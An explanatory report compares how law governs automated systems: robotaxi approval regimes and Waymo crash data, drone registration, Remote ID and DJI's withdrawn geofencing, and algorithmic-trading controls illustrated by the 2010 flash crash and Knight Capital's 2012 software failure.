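Since July 2026, California law has let police send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a car with no driver breaks a traffic law. Emergency officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to avoid the area within two minutes. The California DMV has issued new regulations, and *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (2026) reports that the Teamsters union in California sued over them in August.

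The federal government wants a single national standard to replace what NHTSA calls a patchwork of state rules. In 2017 the House passed a bill that would have raised the limit on exemptions to 100,000 vehicles a year per manufacturer and overridden many state rules, but the Senate never passed its version. Covington noted in June 2026 that members of Congress had proposed numerous bills to create a federal framework or reform exemptions, while Congress was also due to renew its main surface transport law.

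That renewal was running late. *Graves* (Ogozalek, 2026) reported that the House bill would not reach the floor until after the August recess, with a 30 September deadline, and *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer* (Wilson, 2026) said negotiations were still under way in mid-September. Some cities want tighter federal rules. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, backed a bill by Rep. Kevin Mullin on how automated vehicles deal with emergency workers, according to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026).

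### Approval before use in Europe and the UK

In the European Union, a national authority must approve a new type of car before its maker can sell it. The EU extended this system to fully automated vehicles in 2022. The authority reviews how the company manages safety, examines its evidence and has the car tested on a track and on the road. The approval is valid across the EU, although national and local authorities still decide where driverless services may run. The EU initially limited production to 1,500 cars of each type a year. After approval, makers must also monitor their cars and report safety-critical incidents.

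The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to authorize a vehicle as self-driving before anyone can lawfully use it as one. The Act also requires safety principles under which authorized vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company, usually the maker or software developer, must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. A person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for the way the vehicle drives itself.

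The Act also lets regulators correct problems afterwards. They can fine a company, or change, suspend or withdraw its authorization, and independent inspectors can investigate incidents. A company that withholds safety information or gives false information commits a crime, and its senior managers may also be criminally liable. That offence would cover a case like Cruise's. The government planned to start pilot passenger services in spring 2026 and bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how well it works.

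On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted two related measures that set common requirements for automated driving. One is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and the other is a technical regulation that also suits countries where makers certify their own vehicles. The draft of the technical regulation required makers to run a safety management system, monitor their cars after deployment and submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe for its intended use. A safety case lets a regulator judge a system for which no complete set of tests exists, though the company chooses how to make the argument.

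The United States voted in favour, along with China, Japan and European countries. That vote didn't change US law, and NHTSA would have to make its own rule to impose the requirements on carmakers.

### What the crash rates can show

The best independent evidence on robotaxi safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin.

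The researchers used federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies must report minor bumps that human drivers often don't, so the researchers read each crash description and kept only the crashes a person would typically report to the police. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Over Waymo's roughly 50 million driverless miles, that is about 64 crashes; human drivers would have had about 200. Waymo also had 81% fewer injury crashes. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often, and other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often.

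A difference this large is hard to explain away, but the study has limits. Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death, so 50 million miles is too few to show whether Waymo's cars prevent deaths. The data also end in 2024, before the freeway problems and before Waymo's fleet grew to thousands of cars. Crash counts leave out a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching it. The researchers consider their method unsustainable as incidents increase, because someone has to read and classify every description.

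*Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS announcement, says that its results apply only to the driverless vehicles it studied. The results cover the leading company but not Uber's test cars or Cruise's robotaxis, which operated under the same federal rules. A fair judgement of those rules would have to include the companies that failed.

Comparisons between cities are also inconclusive. According to ConsumerAffairs (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco, but 4% above in Austin. Waymo didn't open to the public in Austin until 2025, so the Austin figure is based on relatively little driving. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco result may partly reflect inconsistency in which crashes count as reportable.

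Waymo's safety results were slightly worse in Los Angeles than in Phoenix, and much worse in San Francisco, although Arizona requires much less of companies than California does. If California's permits were responsible for Waymo's safety, its results there should have been better. But results differ far more between Los Angeles and San Francisco, which are under the same state rules, than between Los Angeles and Phoenix. Streets, traffic and crash reporting probably affect these figures more than the permit system does.

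The study is therefore good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but it provides almost no evidence on whether approval before use is safer than correction afterwards. Comparing the two would require crash and mileage data for similar software under both systems, including software from companies that later withdrew. The American reporting order doesn't require companies to report mileage.

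## Drones: binding the pilot, the maker or the machine

A state can control robotaxis by putting conditions on the permits of a few large companies, but drones have hundreds of thousands of owners, most of whom bought one off the shelf and fly it alone. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first placed duties on owners, then on pilots, and later set requirements for the drones themselves. It now proposes to rely more on operating companies and makers. It has never required software that blocks flight into forbidden areas, which the largest maker once provided voluntarily.

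### From a hobby to an aviation problem

In a 1981 circular, the FAA asked people who flew model aircraft to stay below 400 feet and away from full-size aircraft, populated areas and noise-sensitive places. Compliance was voluntary, and it stayed voluntary for hobbyists for more than 30 years. Model aircraft took skill to fly, and many owners belonged to clubs with their own safety rules.

Flight-control software removed most of the skill needed to fly a drone. A quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, isn't stable by itself, so a small onboard computer reads motion sensors hundreds of times a second and adjusts the speed of each motor to keep it level. No person could react fast enough to do this by hand. With a GPS receiver, the computer can also hold the drone still in wind or bring it home if the radio link fails. The pilot only has to choose where it goes. By 2013, a beginner could buy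 such a drone and fly it the same day.

People with no aviation training were now sharing the air with helicopters and crop-spraying aircraft. Controllers keep aircraft apart partly by talking to their pilots, but as Pillard points out in *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), a drone has nobody on board to talk to. In 2019 the FAA received an average of six reported sightings of unauthorized drone flights a day.

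### Whether a small drone is an aircraft

On 17 October 2011 Raphael Pirker flew a small drone around the University of Virginia to take aerial pictures for a paying client. According to the FAA, he flew it through a tunnel with traffic in it, under a crane, within about 100 feet of an active heliport and straight at a person, who had to get out of the way. The FAA ordered him to pay $10,000 for breaking a rule against careless or reckless operation of an aircraft.

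Pirker replied that the rule didn't apply because a model aircraft was not an "aircraft". In March 2014 an administrative law judge agreed. He reasoned that the FAA's 1981 circular and a 2007 policy notice had treated model aircraft separately, and that under the FAA's reading someone who threw a paper plane could face a penalty.

The NTSB, which also hears appeals over FAA penalties, reversed the judge in November 2014. Its decision in *Huerta v. Pirker* relied on the statute's definition of an aircraft as any contrivance "used, or designed to navigate, or fly in, the air". The board found no exception for small or unmanned aircraft. Even if the FAA had chosen not to pursue hobbyists, the law still applied to them. The board sent the case back for a hearing on whether Pirker had been reckless, and he settled in January 2015 for $1,100 without admitting wrongdoing.

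The ruling suggests that robots do not always need new law, since a definition Congress wrote in 1958 still covered Pirker's drone. But it only gave the FAA the power to punish recklessness after the fact. A beginner could not learn from it how close to an airport was too close.

### Registering the owner and testing the pilot

Congress had meanwhile divided drones by purpose. Section 333 of a 2012 law let the FAA allow some drone operations before it had finished writing general rules (Garland, 2018, *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration*). The agency granted thousands of exemptions to businesses, usually on condition that the pilot held a licence for crewed aircraft. Section 336 barred the FAA from making any rule about model aircraft that hobbyists flew within sight and under a national organization's safety guidelines. An estate agent therefore needed an exemption to photograph a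 house, while the owner could fly the same drone there for fun without one, even though the danger to a passing helicopter was the same.

In December 2015 the FAA tried to regulate hobbyists anyway. It required anyone with a drone weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds to register, pay $5 and mark the drone with a registration number. Owners who didn't register risked fines and up to three years in prison. About 760,000 hobbyists registered, according to Kelley Drye's *That Won't Fly*.

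John Taylor, a hobbyist who represented himself in court, argued that section 336 forbade the registration rule. The FAA answered that the law had always required owners to register aircraft and that the agency had merely stopped exempting models. Kavanaugh (2017), in *Taylor v. Huerta*, rejected this because the rule placed new duties and penalties on people who had never had to deal with the FAA. The court struck down registration for model aircraft in May 2017, and Congress restored it that December. In 2018 Congress also narrowed the hobby exemption, so most recreational drones now fall under the same registration and identification rules as commercial ones.

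Taylor also challenged a ban on flying model aircraft around Washington, but lost because he filed too late. He admitted he hadn't known about the ban until the FAA publicized it. If a hobbyist willing to sue the FAA could miss its notice, many casual flyers must have missed it too, which is a serious weakness of rules that depend on each owner knowing them.

For commercial flights, the FAA replaced most individual exemptions in 2016 with a general rule called Part 107. The pilot must pass a knowledge test to get a certificate, keep the drone in sight and get permission before entering restricted airspace. The drone must weigh less than 55 pounds. At first the rule allowed flights only in daylight or twilight. The FAA didn't require makers to prove that their drones were airworthy, and it left the flight-control software largely unexamined. Instead, the pilot had to check the drone before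 take-off.

That arrangement was defensible for a light aircraft that its pilot could see, because the pilot could often notice if the software went wrong and land. It was much weaker for people who flew without learning the rules. The FAA had no easy way to find them, since a drone's registration number is unreadable from the ground.

### Making the drone identify itself

Remote ID deals with this problem by making the drone broadcast its identity. Under a rule the FAA issued in January 2021, a drone must transmit its serial number, position, altitude and speed throughout the flight, along with the location of the pilot's controller. Anyone within radio range can pick up the signal with a phone app. The broadcast doesn't include the owner's name, but the FAA can match the serial number to the registered owner and give the name to the police in an enforcement case.

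The FAA's Remote ID rule places duties on both makers and pilots. Makers had to build Remote ID into new drones from September 2022. Owners of older drones can add a broadcast module, which transmits the take-off point instead of the pilot's current position, but the pilot must then keep the drone in sight. A drone without Remote ID may fly only within the pilot's sight and inside areas the FAA has set aside. Pilots can't switch off the broadcast on a drone that must have it, and if the broadcast fails they must land as soon as practicable.

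Tyler Brennan, a drone pilot and retailer, sued over the rule, arguing that it amounted to constant surveillance without a warrant. The appeals court upheld the rule in July 2022. Pillard wrote for the court that people almost always fly drones in public, where they can't reasonably expect a drone's location to stay private. The decision left room for a later challenge if the police used the signals to track a particular person.

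There is little evidence on how well these rules work. By mid-2022 owners had registered 865,505 drones, 538,172 of them for recreation, but the compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many drones people fly unregistered. The registration figures also don't show how many drones broadcast as they should. The figure of six reports a day predates Remote ID and includes unconfirmed sightings, so it is a poor baseline for judging whether the rule has reduced dangerous flying.

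A more basic objection is that identification doesn't stop anyone from doing harm. An identified pilot can still attack someone, and a person planning an attack can build a drone that transmits nothing. The FAA had such people in mind when it wrote the rule, citing a bombing at a military parade in Yemen, an attempt to kill Venezuela's president and a plot to fly drones into the engines of airliners. It argued that Remote ID helps the police tell law-abiding pilots from possible threats. This works only if drones that don't transmit are unusual, but many small drones lawfully don't, because recreational models of 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less are generally exempt.

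In January 2025, a DJI drone weighing less than 250 grams collided with an aircraft fighting wildfires in Los Angeles, damaging its wing and putting it temporarily out of service. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas* reports that the drone may not have been broadcasting, so the FBI had to find the pilot by other means. The FBI found him and he pleaded guilty, but the aircraft had already missed time over the fires.

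### A safeguard its maker could remove

Geofencing can stop a careless pilot before any harm occurs. The drone compares its GPS position with a stored map of no-fly zones. If it is close to one, it warns the pilot through the app and will not enter (Fortune, 2015). A tourist who has never heard of airspace rules will therefore be unable to fly it over a runway. Geofencing is less effective against a determined person, who can alter the software or build a drone without it.

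DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer market, introduced geofencing in 2013, though no law required it. Its rivals Parrot and Yuneec instead chose a simpler system that kept a drone within a set distance of its take-off point, according to DroneXL's *EASA introduces standard for European drone map to clear confusion* (2022). This limits how far a drone can fly, but doesn't keep it away from an airport if the pilot takes off beside one.

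On 13 January 2025 DJI began turning its US no-fly zones into warnings. The app still alerts pilots, but they can now continue the flight. DJI gave several reasons in a second statement that week. Regulators had not required geofencing in more than a decade, and they held the operator responsible for a flight. DJI's zones around airports also didn't always match the FAA's. A pilot could get immediate FAA approval through an automated system but then have to wait for DJI staff to review a request to unlock the drone, a delay that could be dangerous for a fire crew or search party.

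The complaints about delay and mismatched maps are fair, but they are arguments for better maps and faster unlocking. DJI could, for instance, have unlocked drones for pilots who had the FAA's automated approval and still blocked everyone else. The company also said the system had always been meant for education, not enforcement, which is hard to reconcile with software that prevented drones from flying. It said similar changes in Europe had produced no evidence of increased risk, but gave no figures.

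The Los Angeles collision happened a few days before the US change took effect, so the change can't have caused it. It does show that a geofence can fail to keep a drone away from an aircraft.

DJI's decision is still good evidence that a company can withdraw a safeguard when no law requires it. DJI's voluntary geofencing reached customers eight years before the FAA issued its Remote ID rule. But because DJI made so many of the drones, it could also change what most American pilots were able to do with a single update. It needed nobody's approval and didn't have to show that the airspace would be as safe afterwards. Uber had made a similar choice when it switched off Volvo's emergency braking in its test cars. DJI could not have dropped Remote ID in the same way, because the FAA requires it.

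### What the European Union requires of the maker

The European Union places more duties on the maker. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (2019), makers of most ready-built drones for lower-risk flights must show that each model meets the requirements for its class and sign a declaration that it does. They must correct, withdraw or recall drones that don't comply. The *Annex to Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945*, published by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), lists the requirements. A class C1 drone, for example, must either weigh less than 900 grams or be unlikely to hit a person's head with more than 80 joules of energy. If it loses its radio link, it must recover the link or end the flight in a way that reduces the danger to others.

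The main differences from the US rules for small drones concern what the machine must do for itself.

| Function | United States | EU classes C1 to C3 |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast its identity | Generally required above 250 g | Required |
| Warn the pilot about restricted airspace | Not required | Required |
| Refuse to enter restricted airspace | Not required | Optional |
| Limit its own height | Not required; the pilot must generally stay below 400 feet | Required, at 120 metres or a value the pilot may be able to select |

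The EU calls the warning "geo-awareness", and people often confuse it with geofencing. DroneXL reported in 2022 that new drones in Europe would need geofencing, but the regulation requires only an alert. If a maker adds a function that blocks entry, that function must work smoothly with the flight controls and let the pilot know what it is doing. Suddenly blocking a drone in mid-air could cause a crash.

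The regulation allows software updates to drones already on the market only if the drones still comply afterwards. An update could therefore remove the block from a C1 drone but not the warning, which the regulation requires the maker to provide. DJI replaced its no-fly zones with warnings in Belgium, Germany and France from January 2024 and in the rest of the EU over the following year.

Pilots also have duties under *UAS Operations in the Open and Specific Categories* (2020), an annex to the EU's operating rules. Anyone flying a C1 drone close to people must keep Remote ID and geo-awareness active and up to date. Without updates, the drone's map would soon be wrong, however good the maker's software was.

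These rules still leave out drones that people build for their own use, which need no class label. Hostile flights are a further problem. In February 2026 the Commission published an action plan acknowledging that recent incidents had "highlighted limitations in the current framework" (quoted in DroneLife, 2026). According to Unmanned Airspace, the Commission planned to propose registration and Remote ID for drones above 100 grams, and an interlock that would prevent a drone from taking off until someone enters an operator number. The interlock should catch people who forget to register, but a hostile pilot could presumably enter somebody else's number unless the drone checked it.

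### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

Part 107 relies on a pilot who can see the drone, so it poorly suits deliveries or the inspection of a hundred miles of power line. Companies can apply for a waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight. Without one, they need a chain of observers along the route, which CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* calls a significant limitation after disasters, when the area to inspect can stretch for dozens of miles.

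In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a standing rule that would replace most of these case-by-case decisions. According to Roberson, Inman and Yepez (2025), *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*, it would cover drones that weigh up to 1,320 pounds, including their load, and fly no higher than 400 feet. The drones would take off from sites with controlled access and FAA-approved boundaries, and could not carry people.

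The proposal moves responsibility from the individual pilot to the operating company, which would need an FAA permit for simpler operations or a certificate for larger and riskier ones. The company would appoint a supervisor to answer for the whole operation, and coordinators to watch the flights and step in when necessary. None of them would need a pilot certificate. The proposal assumes that software does most of the flying, so testing one person's knowledge would reveal little about whether a fleet of 50 drones is safe.

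The maker would take on the duty that Part 107 left mostly to the pilot. It would test the drone against industry standards that the FAA had accepted and declare that the drone complied. This is self-certification, as with American cars, except that the operator would also need approval before use. Here too the standard is the difficult part, because a drone's ability to avoid other aircraft is harder to test than its ability to carry a certain weight.

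The rules on avoiding other aircraft have also caused the most dispute. Drones must currently give way to every crewed aircraft. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position electronically would in some circumstances have to give way to the drone. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) lists the exceptions, which include aircraft arriving at or leaving an airport, busy controlled airspace and the most densely populated areas. The FAA considered requiring all low-flying aircraft to carry a transmitter, according to *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* by AOPA, an association of private pilots.

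A drone can receive another aircraft's broadcast cheaply, but it needs cameras, radar or microphones to detect a silent one. The proposal therefore shifts part of the burden from the drone's maker to pilots who have nothing to do with drones. The pilot of an old crop-duster, for example, would have to buy a transmitter or give way to drones. Drones are very hard to see from a moving cockpit, so requiring the pilot to yield may do little good.

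The FAA reopened public comments on this part of the proposal in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would communicate and avoid collisions. A presidential order had required the final rule by 1 February 2026, and DroneXL (2026) attributes the delay mainly to the right-of-way change. The FAA sent a final text to the White House for review on 10 July. The text was still under review on 3 December, four days before a deadline set by Congress, and companies still needed individual permission to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight.

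## Algorithmic trading: limits at the gate to the market

DJI's geofence kept drones out of forbidden airspace whatever the pilot wanted, until the company chose to remove it. Stock and futures markets have similar automatic checks on orders, and the law requires many of them. Regulators in the United States and Europe rely mainly on these checks and don't approve trading algorithms before firms use them. Trading is therefore a good test of whether limiting what software can do is enough when nobody can fully verify the software itself.

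### How an order reaches the exchange

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 500,000 shares in one company. Offering them all at once would push the price down, so the fund gives the order to a broker, a firm with direct access to the exchanges. The broker's software splits this "parent" order into many small "child" orders and spreads them over the day.

The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), which fined Citigroup's London business over a trading error, describes in detail how an order reaches the market. A trader enters a sell order in an order management system. An algorithm splits it into smaller "child orders" and sets the size and timing of each. A router then sends each child order to an exchange, where a computer matches it with someone else's buy order.

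A pre-trade control is an automatic check along this route that blocks an order over a set limit before it reaches the market. A control on the parent order can catch a trader's typing mistake but not a fault in the algorithm further along. A control just before the exchange can catch both, but the orders are small by then, so it may have to add them up to detect a problem.

People can rarely intervene before an algorithm's order reaches the exchange. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade within thousandths or millionths of a second, accounted for roughly 55% of US share trading, according to estimates in the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* (2016).

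### The crash of 6 May 2010

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees US share markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees US futures markets. Their staff jointly investigated the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of their report.

Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%, and standing orders to buy the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, had fallen by 55% since early morning. At 2:32 the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed, which the report didn't name, began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned.

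Its program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If the market traded 20,000 contracts in one minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next. This rule is sensible if high volume means there are plenty of buyers, but high-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and began passing them rapidly among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

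The program was in effect a closed loop with a poor sensor, because it measured how much people were trading instead of whether anyone wanted to keep the contracts. It sold all 75,000 in about 20 minutes. The same company had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, using both manual trading and algorithms that took account of price, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

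The E-mini fell about 3% in the four minutes after 2:41, then another 1.7% in 15 seconds. By then, standing buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, although the sell program kept running until about 2:51.

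Many individual shares kept falling. By about 2:45 many firms' trading systems had paused themselves, as designed, so that staff could check what was happening. Some firms then returned cautiously, and others withdrew altogether. Each pause was reasonable, but together they left few buyers. Some sell orders met only "stub quotes", absurd prices that dealers posted to satisfy a duty to quote a price at all times. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) cites the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares dropped from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

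After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel all trades at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40. This covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. Trades seem easier to reverse than a drug dose, at least when the exchanges act together. But a sale at 59% below the 2:40 price still stood. The prospect of cancellations had also discouraged some firms from trading during the crash, because a firm that bought and sold the same shares could suffer a large loss if the exchanges cancelled only one of the two trades.

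### The dispute over causes

Waddell & Reed denied that it had disrupted the market. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the company said that about 250 firms were trading E-minis during the fall and that the market normally absorbed sales as large as its own easily. The official figures give this some support. By 2:45, sellers who were not just trading in and out had sold more than 80,000 contracts. The company's program had sold about 35,000 of these, a large share but less than half.

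Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, examined E-mini transactions by account on the day of the crash and the three days before. They found that the relationship between prices and the trading of high-frequency traders, whom many people blamed for the crash, didn't change when prices collapsed. It did change for slower market makers, who also buy and resell within the day. The two groups together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. All four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the official report drew on an early version of their study, so the study and the report aren't fully independent.

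That finding suggests that testing each program separately may not prevent such crashes. The fast traders' software apparently behaved as it did on an ordinary day, but that behaviour made the crash worse when combined with a program that treated trading volume as demand.

Another explanation concerns arbitrage, in which traders buy something where it is cheap and sell it where it is more expensive. Arbitrage normally links a large seller in one market to buyers in others. Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, reports that prices for the same shares on different exchanges drifted unusually far apart seconds before the crash. He and his co-author Bart Yueshen argue that arbitrage had weakened, which left the large seller with only local buyers. INSEAD Knowledge adds that the stocks in which arbitrage failed first were also the first to crash. This order of events fits their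 theory, though general market stress that afternoon might have caused both the arbitrage failures and the crash.

In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader based in London. US authorities accused him of "spoofing", or placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, so that other traders would expect prices to fall. The CFTC said in its complaint that he had "directly contributed" to the crash, according to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*. Aldrich and colleagues examined the full record of E-mini orders and thought it highly unlikely that he caused it, because they found little or no relationship between later price movements and orders placed far from the current price, as his were. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea does not establish that he caused the crash.

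It is also unclear whether the five-second pause caused the recovery. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, said the pause gave traders time to supply the orders that led to the recovery, and the official report also treated it as a success. But Aldrich and colleagues noticed that, during the fall, a public data feed had been reporting trades in a large S&P 500 fund later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began to label the late reports as delayed, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could trust the data again. The researchers couldn't separate this effect from that of the pause, which may also have helped the data catch up.

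### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The SEC proposed its main rule on pre-trade controls, the market access rule, in January 2010, four months before the crash. At the time, some brokers let customers send orders straight to exchanges in the broker's name, without checking the orders first. The SEC adopted the rule that November, and its main requirements took effect in July 2011. A broker must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with clearly wrong prices or sizes, and apparent duplicates. The broker chooses the limits, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

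Knight Capital's trading made up about 10% of the volume in US-listed shares. The firm had been subject to the rule for a year when its software failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, traces the failure to a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on the servers that routed its orders.

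Power Peg originally included a counter that stopped it sending child orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers that needed the update, and nobody checked the installation.

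On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the same orders switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept sending child orders after it had filled the customers' orders. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. It bought about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

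From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then noticed a large position building up. Their monitoring tool relied on a person to spot trouble, didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

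Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Staff tried to repair it while it was still trading and removed the new code from the seven servers that worked, so those servers began running Power Peg too. A kill switch, which stops an automated system at once, is of little use if staff don't know when to press it.

### Which limit would have stopped Knight

A cap on the size of each order would not have helped. Knight traded about 397 million shares in 4 million trades, an average of roughly 100 shares each, and no reasonable cap would block an order that small. Knight did have a control that limited how far an order's price could be from the market price, but it didn't apply to these 212 orders because they arrived before the market opened.

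Two other controls would probably have worked. One compares the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares and Knight had already bought 1,000, it would block any further child order for that customer. It could have stopped the fault at the first surplus order, at almost no cost to Knight, if placed just before the exchange.

The other is a limit on the total position. The trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer collected in a single account. Knight had given this account a $2 million limit but hadn't linked the account to anything that could stop new orders. Its unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, or almost $2.5 million per second over the 45 minutes. At that average rate, the account would have passed its limit within the first second. The real rate surely varied, and orders already on their way would have added to the position.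 Even so, since Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, a $2 million position might have cost it around $140,000.

Neither control requires anyone to understand Power Peg, just as the interlocks on the Therac-25 didn't require a full understanding of its code. The market access rule already required both kinds of control. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

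The case is strong evidence that limits can contain a software fault, but it also shows that a rule requiring them achieves little if nobody checks that a firm has connected them. Knight reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they complied. According to the SEC, Knight mainly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router failed. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks mistakenly used test data to generate prices in the live market, and it responded with fixes for that particular problem. An outside inspector could have quickly found the gap by asking what would happen when the account reached $2 million.

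### Price bands and halts

Checks at one broker can't prevent every market crash. Waddell & Reed meant to sell its 75,000 contracts, so its orders were not errors or duplicates, and a capital limit might not have stopped them either. So the exchanges also have limits that apply to everyone's orders together.

In June 2010 the SEC approved "circuit breakers" for individual shares. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, all US exchanges had to stop trading it for five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The pause gave traders time to think, but only after the price had moved.

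Price bands, which the exchanges introduced in April 2013, prevent the extreme trades themselves. For most of the day, a large company's shares can trade only within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes. Shares with an average price of $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. If the market for the shares stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in them pauses for five minutes.

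The first market-wide trading halt now begins when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. The 2010 crash triggered none of the higher thresholds then in force, but today's first threshold would have stopped trading that afternoon.

The bands were severely tested on Monday 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after heavy falls in China. Exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds. These funds hold a collection of shares but trade like a single share. Arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, because traders can buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. Traders couldn't do this reliably while many funds were halted and some of the underlying shares had not yet started trading. Several large funds briefly fell by more than 30%, far more than the shares they held.

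The bands also moved with the price. After each halt, trading resumed around a new and often lower price, and the fund could fall again. Three successive falls of 10% lower a price by 27%. Each fall was within the permitted range, but an investor with a standing order to sell if the price dropped could still lose a large part of their investment.

The bands prevented trades at a cent, but the episode suggests that halting many related securities separately can break the link that Menkveld considers essential to stable prices. The exchanges later changed how they reopen a security after a halt, to reduce the chance of one halt immediately leading to another.

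### Rules for exchanges and trading firms

In 2014 the SEC adopted Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), which covers the computer systems of US exchanges, clearing houses and some large private trading venues. These organizations must test their systems, plan for failures and tell the SEC immediately about most serious faults, with a written notice within 24 hours. They must also report significant system changes every quarter. The regulation doesn't require the SEC to approve each software update, so its controls on changes are lighter than the FDA's.

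The regulation doesn't cover ordinary brokers, even though their software can disrupt an exchange whose own systems are working. It therefore would not have applied to the router that failed at Knight. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending the regulation to the largest brokers, but withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

The European Union put more of the duty on trading firms. Its MiFID II rules, which took effect in January 2018, define algorithmic trading as trading where a computer sets details such as an order's timing, price or size with "limited or no human intervention", as quoted by the FCA. Limited human involvement therefore brings trading under additional rules, whereas medicine used a human intervention test to exempt some software from existing ones.

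A firm must test an algorithm, and any substantial update to it, in an environment separate from the live market before using it. When the firm first releases the algorithm, it must set tight limits, such as a cap on the number of securities the algorithm trades or the value of its orders. The firm also needs a kill switch that can cancel all its outstanding orders on every exchange, and automatic limits on order price, size and number. Exchanges must have their own controls and be able to halt trading.

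One EU requirement would be especially suited to a failure like Knight's. A firm must limit how many times its system can repeat the same strategy, and at that limit the system must shut off until a designated person turns it back on. This would stop a program that kept sending orders after it should have stopped, even if each order was small.

### The dispute over source code

The CFTC considered going further and examining the code. After seeking views on automated trading in a 2013 concept release, it proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT, in November 2015. The proposal included pre-trade controls, testing duties and a requirement that firms keep their source code available for inspection. CFTC and Justice Department staff could have inspected the code without a subpoena, a legal demand that the firm could challenge.

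Trading firms objected strongly because their algorithms are valuable secrets and a leak could ruin a firm. Under a revised proposal in 2016, staff could still have demanded the code without a subpoena through a special procedure, but only after a vote of the commissioners. The CFTC abandoned Regulation AT in 2020 and adopted three principles instead. Futures exchanges must have rules to prevent and limit disruptions from electronic trading, apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The exchanges largely decide the details.

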